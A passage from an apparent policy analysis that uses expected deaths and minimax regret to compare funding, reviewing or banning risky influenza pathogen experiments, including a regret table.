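Their most important point is that, without the experiments, funders could spend the same money on other influenza research, surveillance or vaccines, so *s* should include only the extra benefit of the experiments. If the experiments would cut the natural toll by 4% and the alternatives would cut it by 3%, *s* is 1%. This assumes that the money stays in the field, which a ban on funding the experiments does not guarantee.

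Gronvall's fear that researchers will abandon permitted projects to avoid the penalties has the opposite effect, because *s* should also include the benefit of those projects. If the policy frightens many people away from ordinary work on infectious diseases, the lost benefit could be much larger than that of the ferret experiments.

If a pandemic killed people at a steady rate for three years, the research would have to end it about six months sooner to cut its toll by 17%. A 3.4% cut would require ending it only five or six weeks sooner, which is more plausible if the research helped someone choose a vaccine strain in advance. The evidence makes a 17% benefit very hard to believe, but it does not show whether the true benefit is above or below 3.4%. If the ban removes half of the laboratory risk, it is therefore probably worthwhile whatever the origin of COVID-19. If it removes only a tenth,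 the origin may affect the decision, but so may every other input.

### The choice under minimax regret

An official who cannot put a probability on the benefits could use minimax regret, which keeps the largest regret as small as possible. Suppose that the ban removes a tenth of the laboratory risk, and that the research would cut the natural toll by anything from nothing to 10%. The official could fund the experiments under ordinary rules, ban them or review them case by case. Assume that review averts 70% of the deaths that the ban would avert and gives up 20% of the benefits. Both figures are invented. The regrets, in expected deaths a year, are:

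| | *p* = 0.1, no benefit | *p* = 0.1, 10% benefit | *p* = 0.9, no benefit | *p* = 0.9, 10% benefit | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 8,600 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Review | 2,600 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 17,400 | 0 | 14,000 | 17,400 |

Review has by far the smallest maximum regret. If the official left review off the list, a ban would do slightly better than unrestricted funding, with a maximum regret of 16,400 against 20,000.

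The result depends on the highest benefit the official is willing to consider. If the research could cut the natural toll by no more than about 4.3%, the ban has the smallest maximum regret. Even if the benefit could reach 10%, the ban still has the smallest maximum regret if it removes half of the laboratory risk, at 7,100 compared with 30,000 for review. An official using this rule should therefore find out how much dangerous work would stop without federal money. NIH could start by checking whether any of the 40 projects it suspended in 2025 found other funders or moved abroad.

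The actual policy combines a ban with review, and the missing guidance will determine which experiments are banned and which are reviewed. Officials could reasonably ban work that might give a potential pandemic pathogen new ways to spread between people, where the danger is greatest, and send doubtful cases to the review body. The suspended tuberculosis projects are easier to judge. If an experiment has almost no chance of starting a pandemic, stopping it prevents almost no deaths, so even a small benefit would justify funding it.
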